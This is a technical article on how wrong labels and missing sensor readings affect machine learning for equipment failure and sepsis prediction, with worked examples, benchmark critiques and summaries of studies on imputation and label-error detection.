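One wrong date in a log can mislabel hundreds of examples. Suppose a model uses hourly turbine data to predict whether a bearing will fail within seven days. The bearing fails on 7 March, but the log gives 14 March. The 168 hourly windows before the real failure are then labelled normal, and the 168 after it, when the bearing was already broken, are labelled as warnings. That makes 336 wrong labels, and the model is trained to treat data from a broken bearing as a sign of a coming failure.

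Preventive replacement can also create false failure labels. If a company replaces 20 bearings after five years and logs all 20 as failures, although only two were worn, the model learns the replacement schedule rather than the signs of wear. Unlogged repairs can hide real faults. If a technician tightens a loose coupling and doesn't record it, the previous week's rising vibration is labelled normal in the training data.

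Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, argue that plants can still get useful labels at almost no extra cost from emergency shutdown logs, investigation reports and routine replacement orders. They acknowledge that archives favour severe, easily recognised failures and often leave out slow degradation. Their argument seems right for shutdowns and investigations, but a scheduled replacement is much weaker evidence of a fault, since it may reflect only the part's age.

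Even a perfect hospital record may not show whether to label a patient as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because definitions of sepsis differ. A definition from the early 1990s requires an infection and two of four signs, which include fever and a fast pulse. The 2016 definition requires evidence that organs are failing. A patient with pneumonia, a temperature of 38.5 °C, a pulse of 100 and no sign of organ failure has sepsis under the older definition but not under the newer one.

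### Random, class-dependent and time-dependent errors

A noise transition matrix gives the probability that a case whose true class is i is labelled as class j. Suppose a plant's data contains 10,000 time windows, of which 100 precede a failure. Staff label all 100 correctly, but also mislabel 1% of the others as preceding a failure.

| True state | Recorded as normal | Recorded as failure |
|---|---|---|
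| Normal (9,900 windows) | 99% | 1% |
| Failure ahead (100 windows) | 0% | 100% |

The 1% amounts to 99 windows, so 99 of the 199 failure labels are false. A perfect model would flag only the 100 real failures, and its recall, the share of recorded failures that it catches, would be 100/199, or about 50%. Plant operators would conclude that the model misses half of all failures. Copying the rare failure windows to balance the training set would copy the falsely labelled ones too.

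Missing labels distort a different score, precision, which is the share of alarms that are real. If staff record only 70 of the 100 failures and make no other mistakes, a perfect model has a recall of 100%, but 30 of its 100 alarms look false, so its precision seems to be 70%.

*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) defines two common patterns of label errors. In uniform noise, a label is wrong with probability ε and is equally likely to become any of the other classes. With 11 classes and ε = 20%, each wrong class has a 2% chance. In class-dependent noise, some mix-ups are more likely than others, as when technicians regularly record a misaligned shaft as a bearing fault. This pattern is more dangerous because the model can learn the errors as a rule. The paper cites work in which 20% class-dependent noise cut accuracy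 by up to about 20%.

Both definitions assume that, within each true class, the chance of a labelling error doesn't depend on the readings. Maintenance logs probably often break this assumption, because staff are likely to miss failures that barely show in the readings.

The matrix can also change over time. If technicians logged 60% of faults until July, when the plant bought new software, and 95% afterwards, the recorded failure rate would jump by 58% even though the machines were no worse. A misdated failure also causes time-dependent errors, because the wrong labels fall in one block next to the event. Random errors partly average out over a long record, but a block gives the model many consecutive examples of the same mistake.

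### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning looks for labels that disagree with a model's predictions. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe several versions. Applied to the 10,000 windows above, with made-up predictions, one of them works like this:

1. Split the machines into groups. Train a model on all but one group and predict the group left out, and repeat until every window has a prediction from a model that never saw its machine.
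2. Calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class among the windows recorded as belonging to it. Say this is 0.45 for failure and 0.98 for normal.
3. Give each window a confident class if its probability for that class passes the threshold. A window with a 50% probability of failure counts as a confident failure. One with a 10% probability passes neither threshold, so it stays out of the count.
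4. Compare the confident classes with the recorded labels.

| Recorded label | Confidently failure | Confidently normal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (199) | 90 | 80 | 29 |
| Normal (9,801) | 5 | 9,000 | 796 |

5. Scale each row up to its full size. Of the 170 failure labels with a confident class, 80 look wrong, and 199 × 80/170 gives an estimate of 94 wrong labels. The truth is 99.
6. Send an engineer the 94 windows recorded as failures to which the model gave the lowest probability of failure. Do the same for the normal windows, where the estimate is five errors.

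Separate thresholds matter when failures are rare, because a model may seldom give any window a failure probability above 0.5. With that threshold for both classes, the method would miss many real failures that staff had recorded as normal.

The five suspects among the normal windows all come from healthy machines that look as if they are failing, since no failure is missing from the log in this example. It is worse when confident learning lists a genuine failure, perhaps the most valuable one in the record, as a labelling error. This will happen if a type of failure has occurred only once, because the model has never seen it in the other groups and will confidently call it normal.

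Step 1 splits the data by machine because neighbouring windows from one machine overlap, and a misdated failure gives them all the same wrong label. If some of these windows are in the training set, the model learns the wrong label and predicts it for the rest, so its predictions match the labels.

### How many wrong labels the detectors find

Pickler and colleagues introduced errors into 20% of the training labels in seven tabular datasets, had each method flag as many labels as there were errors, and scored it by the share of wrong labels it missed. Their most consistent method averages the model's predicted probabilities throughout training, because models tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later. It then ranks each case by how far the average probability of the most likely other class exceeds that of the recorded class.

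| Data | Wrong labels planted | Missed by the averaging method | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces of unborn babies | 340 | 31% | 41% |
| Body movements from phone sensors | 1,470 | 8% | 26% |
| Satellite readings | 887 | 11% | 12% |
| Electric motor faults | 8,776 | 0.6% | 19% |

The confident learning column is for the version described above. Its poor result on motors may be due to the splitting, because each model has less data to train on and models trained on different groups may not be equally confident. Pickler and colleagues conclude that held-out predictions are usually not worth the extra computing. This may not hold for sensor records, because their study tested no time series and overlapping windows make memorising easier.

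Labelling mistakes made by people are harder to find than ones added artificially. On a standard set of small photographs with 20% uniform noise, the averaging method missed 7% of the wrong labels. It missed 23% when the errors came from human labellers, even though they affected only 9% of the photographs. Most detectors did no better than chance on one class of clothing pictures, which had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. A plant where half of the recorded failures are false risks the same problem.

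The methods also need to know roughly how many labels are wrong. Pickler and colleagues supplied the true number, which a plant doesn't have.

Myrtakis and colleagues tested self-influence, which estimates how strongly a training case affects the model's error on that same case. A mislabelled case tends to score high because nothing else in the data supports its label. Self-influence worked well for uniform label noise above 10%. None of the four signals they compared could detect anomalous inputs, however, so sensor data still need a separate check.

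*TimeLAVA*, by Liu, Quan and colleagues (2026), was built for time series and needs no trained model. It cuts a record into overlapping segments, compares each one with a reference set that has verified labels, and gives a low value to segments that match badly. Liu and colleagues report that it detects wrong labels better than earlier methods on health, finance and industrial data. The plant must first build the verified set, though, and a real failure unlike anything in that set would also get a low value.

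### Training on corrupted time series

Zhong and colleagues tested how much wrong labels hurt a model that learns from a sensor record. They used 25 channels of measurements from computer servers, training a small neural network on the first half of the record, which contained 43 incidents, and testing it on the second half, which contained 29. They corrupted up to 10% of the training labels in two ways, by flipping single labels at random and by marking whole blocks of normal operation as incidents.

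The network was fairly robust to randomly flipped labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed between 19.0 and 23.5, so the worst result was about a fifth below the best. All of these scores are low, but the labels were still useful, since CATCH, a detector that uses no labels, scored only 15.3.

Blocks of wrong labels did more damage. Zhong and colleagues report that the network fell behind CATCH on a measure of how well the alarms line up with the incidents once 3–5% of the labels were wrong. In their main results, however, the network was slightly behind even with clean labels, at 55.6 against 56.6, so the exact crossing point is doubtful. The network stayed ahead throughout on the measures of ranking and certainty.

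This tolerance may well not carry over to rare failures. Incidents made up 25% of the training record, so flipping 10% of all labels made about a quarter of the incident labels false. In the plant with 100 failures in 10,000 windows, flipping 10% of the labels would leave 90 true failure labels and 990 false ones, so 92% of the failure labels would be wrong.

### Requiring two sources out of three

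One way to get cleaner labels is to require more evidence for each failure. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, did this for 72 similar machines in nine factories, using two years of data from 81 sensor channels per machine. They accepted a failure only if at least two of three sources (operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records) supported it. Experts reviewed ambiguous cases. They treated planned maintenance as background information where the schedule was known in advance, which avoids counting scheduled replacements as failures.

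Suppose each source catches 80% of real failures and falsely reports a failure in 1% of normal windows, and the sources make errors independently. In the 10,000-window example, the rule compares with a single source as follows.

| Rule | Real failures kept (of 100) | False failures | Share of failure labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source alone | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| Two of three sources | 90 | 3 | 3% |

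The two-of-three rule does better on both counts here, but it needs good sources. If each source catches only 60% of failures, at least two will agree on only 65% of them, and the plant loses about a third of its rarest data. The sources also have to be independent, and often they aren't. When a faulty sensor trips a machine, the controller stores a code and the operator writes "tripped" in the log. These count as two sources, so the rule confirms a machine failure that never happened.

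Poland and colleagues do not report how many events the rule rejected, so nobody can say what they lost by using it. They also did not train a model on single-source labels for comparison. The rule may also have caused some wrong labels. They label a window positive if a confirmed failure follows it and negative otherwise. If a real failure had only one source and the experts did not accept it anyway, the weeks before it were labelled normal. Leaving those weeks out would have been safer.

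They also discarded data after each failure until the machine was running normally again, and any window that overlapped a gap of more than five minutes. The second exclusion could remove a lot of data. Each of the model's examples covers 30 days, and a new one starts every hour. If "window" means the whole 30 days, a single six-minute gap removes 720 examples, and a machine with one such gap a month would have almost none left. The study reports the total before exclusions, about 1.26 million machine-hours, but not after.

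Losing failures matters more when few are left. In clean-label tests by Zhong and colleagues on two datasets, methods that learn from labels began to outperform label-free methods after five to seven recorded incidents. A fleet with hundreds of failures can use a strict rule, but a plant with eight probably cannot, and its engineers would do better to investigate each doubtful case.

Poland and colleagues trained on 43 machines, tuned on 14 and tested on the other 15. For failures within 30 days, the model reached a recall of 80%, a precision of 82% and an AUROC of 0.82. The same rule produced the test labels, so these scores do not account for failures the rule misses. The team lists unrecorded faults and unlogged repairs as remaining sources of error, and did not measure how often its experts agreed.

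### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals. Its first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression that Epic developed from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians began treating it. A model trained on this label learns to predict what clinicians do. It can score well by detecting the tests that clinicians order shortly before treatment because they already suspect sepsis, in which case its predictions give them no new information.

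*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met either of two definitions. The surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention requires treatment of a presumed infection together with failing organs. The other definition requires a billing code for sepsis, plus two of the older signs of sepsis, such as fever, and one sign of organ failure, with all three signs occurring within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

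The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alarm threshold studied, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about one alarm in eight was correct. It missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the ones an alarm might have helped.

The change of label is only one possible reason for the shortfall:

- Patients in Michigan may have differed from those at the three original health systems, and a change of patients alone can move an AUROC a long way.
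- The data were several years newer, and American hospitals had switched to a new set of billing codes in October 2015.
- The 0.63 is for whole stays. When the researchers scored individual predictions on whether sepsis would begin within four hours, the AUROC was 0.76, at the bottom of Epic's range.

Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals must do before using the model. Moving the alarm threshold could have changed the number of alarms and missed cases, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Retraining on local data could have changed the AUROC too. To find out how much of the drop in performance came from the label, somebody would have to test the model on the same stays under both definitions.

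Later work supports the suspicion that the model was following the doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the same university. The model's AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also dropped predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood culture or antibiotics, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

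By then Epic had changed the model. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 and 2024 results therefore apply to the original model, not the current version.

### Wrong answers in public benchmarks

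Researchers compare anomaly detectors on public datasets, and errors in the labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose a record contains ten real faults, but its labels omit two of them and mark two quiet periods as faults. Detector A finds all ten real faults and nothing else. Scored against the labels, it appears to catch eight of ten faults and raise two false alarms. Detector B finds only the eight labelled real faults and flags one of the mislabelled quiet periods. It appears to catch nine of ten with no false alarms, so it ranks above A, even though A made no errors.

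Wu and Keogh (2021) made the best-known case against the older datasets in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*. One popular record of New York taxi trips labels a few unusual days, such as Thanksgiving and Christmas, but not other holidays that look just as odd, so a detector that flags Independence Day loses points. They listed three further flaws:

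- Many anomalies are trivial. A single line of code solved about 86% of the 367 series in a benchmark from Yahoo.
- Some records contain far more anomalies than a real plant would.
- Anomalies often come near the end of a record, so a detector that simply flags the last readings does well.

A scoring practice called point adjustment made matters worse. If a detector flags any reading within a labelled incident, every reading in that incident counts as detected. Suppose a detector flags 1% of readings at random in a record with 9,000 normal readings and one incident of 1,000 readings. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in the incident, so all 1,000 count as detected, and it will raise about 90 false alarms. Its precision is then 92%, its recall 100% and its F1 score 96%. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*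 that random scores could beat published methods this way.

Newer benchmarks address some of these labelling problems. Wu and Keogh released an archive of 250 series with exactly one anomaly each, so a detector only has to locate it, and there are no other events whose labels could be missing or misdated. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 series selected from 40 datasets after checks on label quality. The paper also recommended a score that averages over all alarm thresholds and allows some tolerance at the edges of each incident, so a slightly misdated label does less harm. On TSB-AD, simple statistical methods often beat neural networks.

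The five datasets Zhong and colleagues used come from this family of benchmarks, and they still have problems. In the test half of one, 49% of the readings are anomalous, and random guessing gets 89 out of 100 on the tolerant score. Another has a single incident in its test half, so one label largely decides the ranking. On the server data, random guessing scored 71 on a common measure of how well alarms match incidents, while the trained network scored 64. A corrected version of that measure gave random guessing 12 and the network 56. Before choosing a detector from a published table, it helps to check how random guessing scored.

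### When relabelling helps

Suppose an engineer reviews n suspect labels, of which a share p are wrong, and misjudges a share e of all the cases. The engineer corrects p(1 − e)n labels and spoils (1 − p)en. The net gain is the difference, which simplifies to

(p − e) × n

Reviewing a set of labels reduces errors only if the labels are wrong more often than the reviewer is. If 85 of the 94 labels flagged by confident learning are wrong and the engineer misjudges 10%, the review removes about 76 errors. If the same plant has all 9,801 windows recorded as normal reviewed, and none of them is actually a failure, a reviewer with a 1% error rate will add about 98 false failures, almost as many errors as the plant started with.

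Letting the model change the labels by itself is riskier than having a person review them. With two classes, switching every label on the list corrects the wrong ones and spoils the correct ones, so it helps only if more than half are wrong. The heart traces in the benchmark had 340 wrong labels. The averaging method also listed 340 labels, but about 104 of those were correct, so it missed about 104 wrong ones. Automatic relabelling would have spoiled the correct labels on the list and left the missed errors in place, cutting the total from 340 to about 208 at best. It could have done worse, because the traces had three classes and the model could have replaced one wrong label with another. A perfect human reviewer would have left only the 104 or so missed errors. Pickler and colleagues assumed perfect relabelling throughout, and they warn that real relabelling can introduce new errors.

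Deleting suspects is a third option, and Pickler and colleagues cite work in which it improved models even when detection was imperfect. Deletion suits common classes, but nine of the 94 suspects above are real failures, and deleting them would remove 9% of the plant's failure examples.

Test data need more care than training data. If engineers recheck only the cases where the model disagrees with the label, they will fix label errors that lower its score but miss those that raise it, so the score will rise even if the model is no better. It is fairer to recheck a random sample, or every recorded failure plus a random sample of normal windows, without showing the reviewers the model's predictions.

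When an event is misdated, it is best to correct the date itself. Moving the bearing failure from 14 March back to 7 March fixes all 336 labels at once, whereas an engineer judging the windows one by one would make some new mistakes. If two hospitals' labels disagree because they define sepsis differently, neither label is wrong, and relabelling to match one hospital hides the choice of definition. Developers can keep both labels, train on the one that matches the decision the alarm is meant to support, and report the model's score on each.

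## Filling the gaps, or predicting without filling them

Most machine learning models need a number for every input, so when sensor readings are missing, a developer has to replace them with estimates (imputation) or choose a model that accepts blanks.

### The options, from the simplest up

The simplest option is to drop every record that has a blank. If a model uses 20 sensors and each one loses 5% of its readings independently, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the records are complete, so the developer throws away nearly two-thirds of the data. Dropping records doesn't help once the model is running, because the operator still needs a forecast when a reading is missing.

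The next few options fill the gap with simple arithmetic. Suppose a gas turbine's exhaust temperature reads 572 °C, the next three readings are missing, and the one after them is 584 °C. The true values in the gap were 576, 590 and 583 °C, because the turbine briefly worked harder. The temperature averages 550 °C over the whole record, and it normally equals 500 plus twice the power in megawatts. The power meter read 37.5, 44.5 and 41.5 MW during the gap.

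| Method | Filled values (°C) | Average error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the record | 550, 550, 550 | 33 |
| Last value carried forward | 572, 572, 572 | 11 |
| Straight line between the neighbours | 575, 578, 581 | 5 |
| Regression on power | 575, 589, 583 | 0.7 |

Carrying the last value forward works well for quantities that change slowly, and it uses only past readings. Interpolation needs the reading after the gap, so it can repair old records but can't help a model that has to predict during the gap. It can also make a forecaster look too good in testing. The filled value of 578 depends on the later reading of 584, so a model tested on predicting that reading already has information about it in its input.

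Regression on other sensors is the only method in the table that recovers the peak. However, it needs those sensors to be working, and a failed link often cuts off several at once. It also fills the gap with the values expected from a healthy machine. If a fault had pushed the exhaust 20 °C above the level expected for the machine's power, the filled values would not show it, and a detector that looks for departures from normal behaviour would miss it.

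When several columns have gaps, a program can take each column in turn, predict its missing values from the other columns, and repeat until the estimates settle. MissForest does this with many decision trees. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, runs the analysis on each completed copy of the data, and averages the results. The spread between the runs shows how much the answer depends on the filled-in values.

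Neural networks can fill gaps using a whole window of readings at once. Developers train them by hiding known values and correcting the networks' guesses. SAITS, an attention network, learns how to weight readings from any sensor at any time in the window to estimate each missing value. CSDI, a diffusion model, starts with random noise in the gaps and removes it in many small steps, so each run gives a different plausible result.

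Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced a faster method, MDTIM, in *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training*. It divides each sensor's range into 40 bins and marks every blank with a special symbol. For each blank, the network estimates the probability that the missing value falls in each bin, and MDTIM fills in the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. If the network gave 70% to a bin centred on 10 and 30% to one centred on 20, MDTIM would fill in 13. On a record of household energy use with 30% of the values removed, the average error in normalised units was 0.177 for SAITS, 0.094 for CSDI and 0.044 for MDTIM. Filling the whole test set took CSDI about 7 minutes and MDTIM 13 seconds.

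The last option is to leave the gaps unfilled. XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted decision trees, accepts blanks directly. At each split, such as "is the temperature above 80 °C?", it tries sending the blanks down each branch during training and keeps the choice that gives the smaller error. Some neural networks learn a set of numbers to represent a missing value. Developers can get a similar effect with any model by putting a constant in each blank and adding a missingness indicator.

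### Why the best guess can give a bad prediction

Reconstruction error measures how far filled values are from deliberately hidden true values, while downstream performance measures how good the final prediction is. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, even in a very simple case.

Suppose the quantity to predict is y = x². For example, the heat a current produces in a cable depends on the square of the current. Suppose also that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but its value is missing and no other sensor gives any clue to it. The best guess for x is 0, and squaring that guess predicts y = 0. But the average of x² is 1, the variance of x, so the best prediction of y is 1.

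| Method | Mean squared error in x | Mean squared error in y |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in 0 and square it | 1 | 3 |
| Fill in one random draw and square it | 2 | 4 |
| Fill in five random draws, square each, average the squares | 2 for each draw | 2.4 |
| Predict 1 whenever x is missing | Nothing filled in | 2 |

Filling in 0 gives the smallest possible error in x, but averaging the predictions from the five draws gives a smaller error in y, even though each draw is a worse guess at x. With k draws, the error in y is 2 + 2/k, which approaches the best possible value of 2 as k grows. Multiple imputation therefore suits a model that the developer can't change, because averaging the model's predictions over plausible values of the input gives the right answer whether the relationship is curved or straight.

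Retraining makes the problem easier. A flexible model trained on records with 0 in every blank can learn to treat an exact 0 as missing, since a real reading is almost never exactly 0. It then predicts 1 at 0 and x² everywhere else.

*Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) explains why this holds generally. The best possible prediction is the pattern-based one described earlier, the average outcome among cases with the same observed values and the same pattern of gaps. A 2021 proof shows that a model trained on filled data approaches the accuracy of this prediction as the data grow, for every missingness mechanism and almost every fixed filling rule, including filling every gap with a constant. The model must be flexible enough to learn any relationship, and the gaps it meets in use must be of the same kind as those in training, because a pattern-based prediction can fail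 when the reasons for the gaps change.

Real data often fall short of these conditions. In the example, the model has to predict almost 0 when x is 0.01 and then jump to 1 when x is exactly 0, and a neural network needs many examples to learn such a sharp jump. Rounding causes another problem. If the sensor reports whole numbers, 38% of its real readings are 0. With a fifth of the values missing, about 40% of the zeros in the filled record are gaps. The model receives the same input for both kinds of zero, so its best prediction is about 0.44 for all of them, which is far too high for the real zeros and far too low for the gaps.

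A missingness indicator solves both problems. If m is 1 when x is missing and 0 otherwise, then x² + m is the best prediction in every case, and the model has no jump to learn.

Accurate filling matters most when the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs. A linear model can't treat one value as a code for "missing", and it predicts best when each blank holds the best guess of the missing reading. Even for a linear model, filling the gaps with a constant can be enough if many sensors overlap and the gaps are completely random, because the other sensors make up for the missing one.

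### Small gains in tables of data

Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested how much accurate filling helps in practice. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 complete datasets, filled the gaps with four methods, and trained three kinds of model on the results. They scored both the filled values and the predictions by R², the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect.

When half the values were missing, the best filling method beat filling with the mean by roughly 0.3 in the R² of the filled values. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, an improvement of that size raised the R² of the predictions by only about 0.0075. Accurate filling helped a small neural network more. On a bicycle-hire dataset, the R² of its predictions rose by 0.23 for each 1.0 increase in the R² of the filled values, but this benefit disappeared when the network also received missingness indicators.

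The indicators generally improved predictions, which is surprising because the gaps were random and held no information about the outcome. The researchers then shuffled the indicators within each record, so that a model could still count the gaps but not tell which values were missing. This made the neural networks worse and left XGBoost unchanged. The result fits the explanation that an indicator helps a model treat filled values differently from real ones, as in x² + m.

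More recent work also finds a weak link between how accurately a method fills gaps and how well the resulting model predicts. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) ranked filling methods on 98 classification datasets, once by reconstruction error and once by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the filled data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 when only the training data had gaps and 0.32 when the test data had them too, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

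The 0.16 may make the link look weaker than it is. In that setting, all the conventional methods recovered between 95.7% and 96.0% of the accuracy possible with complete data. With results this close, the methods' order is largely due to chance, and no measure of filling could predict it. The 0.32 is better evidence because the results were further apart, from 85.9% to 89.0%. Filling with the column mean (or the most common category) did best, and MissForest did worst.

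Salvador and colleagues also tried adjusting the filled values to help the classifier. Their method adds a correction to an ordinary estimate and trains the correction together with the classifier, penalising large changes. When the training and test data had the same kind and share of gaps, it was no better than filling with the mean. When 30% of the values were missing in training and 50% in testing, it outperformed the best conventional method in 82% of cases, by 14 percentage points of accuracy on average. When the share rose from 10% to 30%, it did so in only 25% of cases. Developers who expect many more gaps in use than in training therefore have a reason to try it.

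### Two forecasting studies that seem to disagree

Sensor records are time series, and the evidence on whether to fill gaps in them looks contradictory. In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed 20% to 70% of the values from several records, then trained forecasting models either on the incomplete records or on versions filled in by a neural network called TimesNet. On readings from 325 traffic sensors, TimeXer, a recent forecasting model, had an average error of 0.125 when trained on the incomplete record and 0.135 when trained on the filled one.

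That is one forecaster on one dataset. The main results cover seven forecasters on four datasets:

| Record | Forecasters with a lower average error after filling | TimeXer's error without and with filling |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PEMS-BAY | 1 of 7 | 0.125, 0.135 |
| Traffic, METR-LA | 6 of 7 | 0.321, 0.298 |
| Power transformer, ETTh1 | 0 of 7 | 0.314, 0.347 |
| Electricity | 0 of 7 | 0.029, 0.083 |

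Filling the gaps made forecasts worse in 21 of the 28 comparisons, and on the electricity record it more than doubled every forecaster's error. On METR-LA it lowered the average error for six forecasters but raised the mean squared error for six. This suggests that it improved typical forecasts but made the largest errors larger, which would leave a grid operator worse off overall.

The comparison put the filling method at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues trained TimesNet on records with 10% of the values missing and then used it to fill records with up to 70% missing. A filling method trained on records with more gaps might have done better. The forecasters that received "incomplete" data also needed some number in each blank. This was probably zero, which is close to the mean in normalised data, so the study may have compared filling blanks with a constant against filling them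 with a neural network trained on too few gaps.

Another test used an air-quality record with real gaps, where about 10% of the values were missing. All 11 models did worse after training on the filled version, with average errors 6% to 19% higher.

Kim and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They filled the gaps in the household energy record separately with SAITS, CSDI and MDTIM, and gave each version to the same forecaster, PatchTST. Forecasts based on MDTIM had errors 16% to 19% lower than those based on CSDI, and up to 26% lower than those based on SAITS. Twelve steps (two hours) ahead, the errors were 0.200 for MDTIM, 0.237 for CSDI and 0.254 for SAITS.

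### Does a fixed forecaster explain the difference?

Kim and colleagues trained PatchTST once, on complete data, and then left it unchanged. Its training data contained no filled values, so it treated every estimate as a real reading. Yang and colleagues trained each forecaster on the kind of data it would receive, with gaps or with filled values. The results match the theory, which predicts that a fixed model will benefit from accurate filling and that a flexible model that can train on gaps will benefit much less.

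The two studies also compared different things, so both results can be right. Yang and colleagues compared filling with not filling, whereas Kim and colleagues compared better and worse filling, with no unfilled record. Even with the fixed forecaster, prediction improved much less than filling did. In the test with 30% of the values missing, MDTIM's reconstruction error was less than half of CSDI's, but its forecasts were less than a fifth better.

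A study of simulated aircraft engines counts against this explanation. Tang (2026), in *A deep learning framework for remaining useful life prediction of turbofan engines*, used NASA data to predict how many cycles each engine had left before failure. Tang set 10% to 30% of each engine's 21 sensors to zero for a whole window of 30 cycles, blanked scattered readings, and added bias and drift. A neural network repaired the data before passing them to the prediction model. The root mean squared error was 12.15 cycles with the repair step and 16.89 without it, although the model without the repair step had also trained on faulty data.

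So retraining on faulty data does not always make repair unnecessary. But three features of Tang's test favour repair:

- The repair network trained on pairs of damaged and intact records, so it received the true values, while the model without it did not.
- The full system had 7.8 million adjustable parameters, compared with 2.9 million for the prediction model alone.
- Tang had standardised the readings, so a zero meant "average for this sensor", and the prediction model apparently had no indicator to show which zeros were real.

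The training set also contained only 100 engines, whereas the theory assumes unlimited data. With so few examples, a network may do better if a separate step teaches it how the sensors relate to one another.

Tang did not report the error on intact data, so we can't say how much of the lost accuracy the repair recovered. *Toward Accurate RUL and SoH Estimation Using Reinforced Graph-Based Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Akbari Pour, Bijarchi and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 14 models on the same group of engines with complete data, with errors from 10.8 to 16.9 cycles. Tang's error with repaired data would rank in the better half of these, and the error without repair would tie with the worst. This suggests that repair brought performance back to a normal level, though the comparison is loose because the models differ.

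The fixed forecaster probably explains much of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly. A test would train one forecaster on complete data and an identical one on data with gaps, then give both the same filled and unfilled records. Until then, the 16% to 26% is best read as the benefit of better filling for a model that the user can't retrain.

### Filling only the gaps that are easy to fill

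A developer can fill some gaps and leave others blank. In *Impute With Confidence*, Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025) filled gaps in intensive care records only where the network's estimates of the missing values had fairly low uncertainty.

One method fills a gap only when its estimates of the missing value agree closely. It produces these estimates using dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Dropout stays on after training, and the network runs 16 times for each record. If the 16 estimates of a missing heart rate all lay between 81 and 84, while those of a missing blood pressure ranged from 60 to 95, the method would fill in the heart rate and leave the blood pressure blank. In tests on hidden values, the filling errors grew steadily as the spread of the estimates increased, so the spread does help separate easy gaps from hard ones.

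The researchers then used the first 24 hours of six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, to predict which patients would die in hospital. They used boosted trees, which accept missing values, and added indicators showing which values were missing. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes because it averages precision over all levels of recall. On records from many American hospitals, one version did best when it filled only the 60% of gaps it was most confident about, rather than none or all of them. On records from Bern, the best share to fill was 20%.

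These two cases are the clearest, and other combinations of dataset and method showed no obvious best share. The scores also come from validation data, the same data a developer would use to choose the share, so the gain on new patients is probably smaller. The idea is still attractive because it takes little extra work if the prediction model already accepts blanks.

Some developers train models on very incomplete records without filling the gaps. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40 million hours of data from wearable devices. Each example covers one day, with 26 measurements a minute of signals such as heart rate, movement and skin temperature. On average, 49% of a day's values were missing, and none of the 1.6 million days was complete, so dropping incomplete records would have left nothing to train on.

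The model divides each measurement into ten-minute pieces, giving 3,744 pieces a day in total. It uses the same learned symbol for missing pieces and for pieces the researchers hid on purpose. During training, the model reconstructs only the hidden pieces, because only their true values are known. The researchers hid pieces in three ways that resemble real gaps: scattered pieces, whole stretches of time (as when somebody takes off the device) and whole sensors.

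The finished model supports tasks such as recognising activities and detecting high blood pressure. The team reports that removing sensors or parts of the day reduced its performance much less than it reduced that of an earlier model trained on filled data. The earlier model also divided the data into differently shaped pieces, so filling may not account for the whole difference. Removing night-time readings particularly hurt the prediction of high blood pressure, which makes medical sense because night-time signals help diagnose it.

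### Why random gaps flatter the filling methods

Most of these results come from complete records in which researchers made the gaps themselves.

| Study | Gaps in the prediction tests |
|---|---|
| Le Morvan and Varoquaux | Random deletion of 20% or 50% of the values, plus a test in which the chance of a gap rose with the value |
| Salvador and colleagues | Simulated gaps of all three mechanisms, from 10% to 80% of the values |
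| Kim and colleagues | Simulated gaps |
| Yang and colleagues | Random deletion of 20% to 70%, plus one air-quality record with real gaps |
| Tang | Random sensors and readings set to zero on simulated engines |
| Weatherhead and Goldenberg | Real gaps, without patients who had more than 12 hours missing in a row |
| Xu and colleagues (wearables) | Real gaps, without days that were more than 80% missing |

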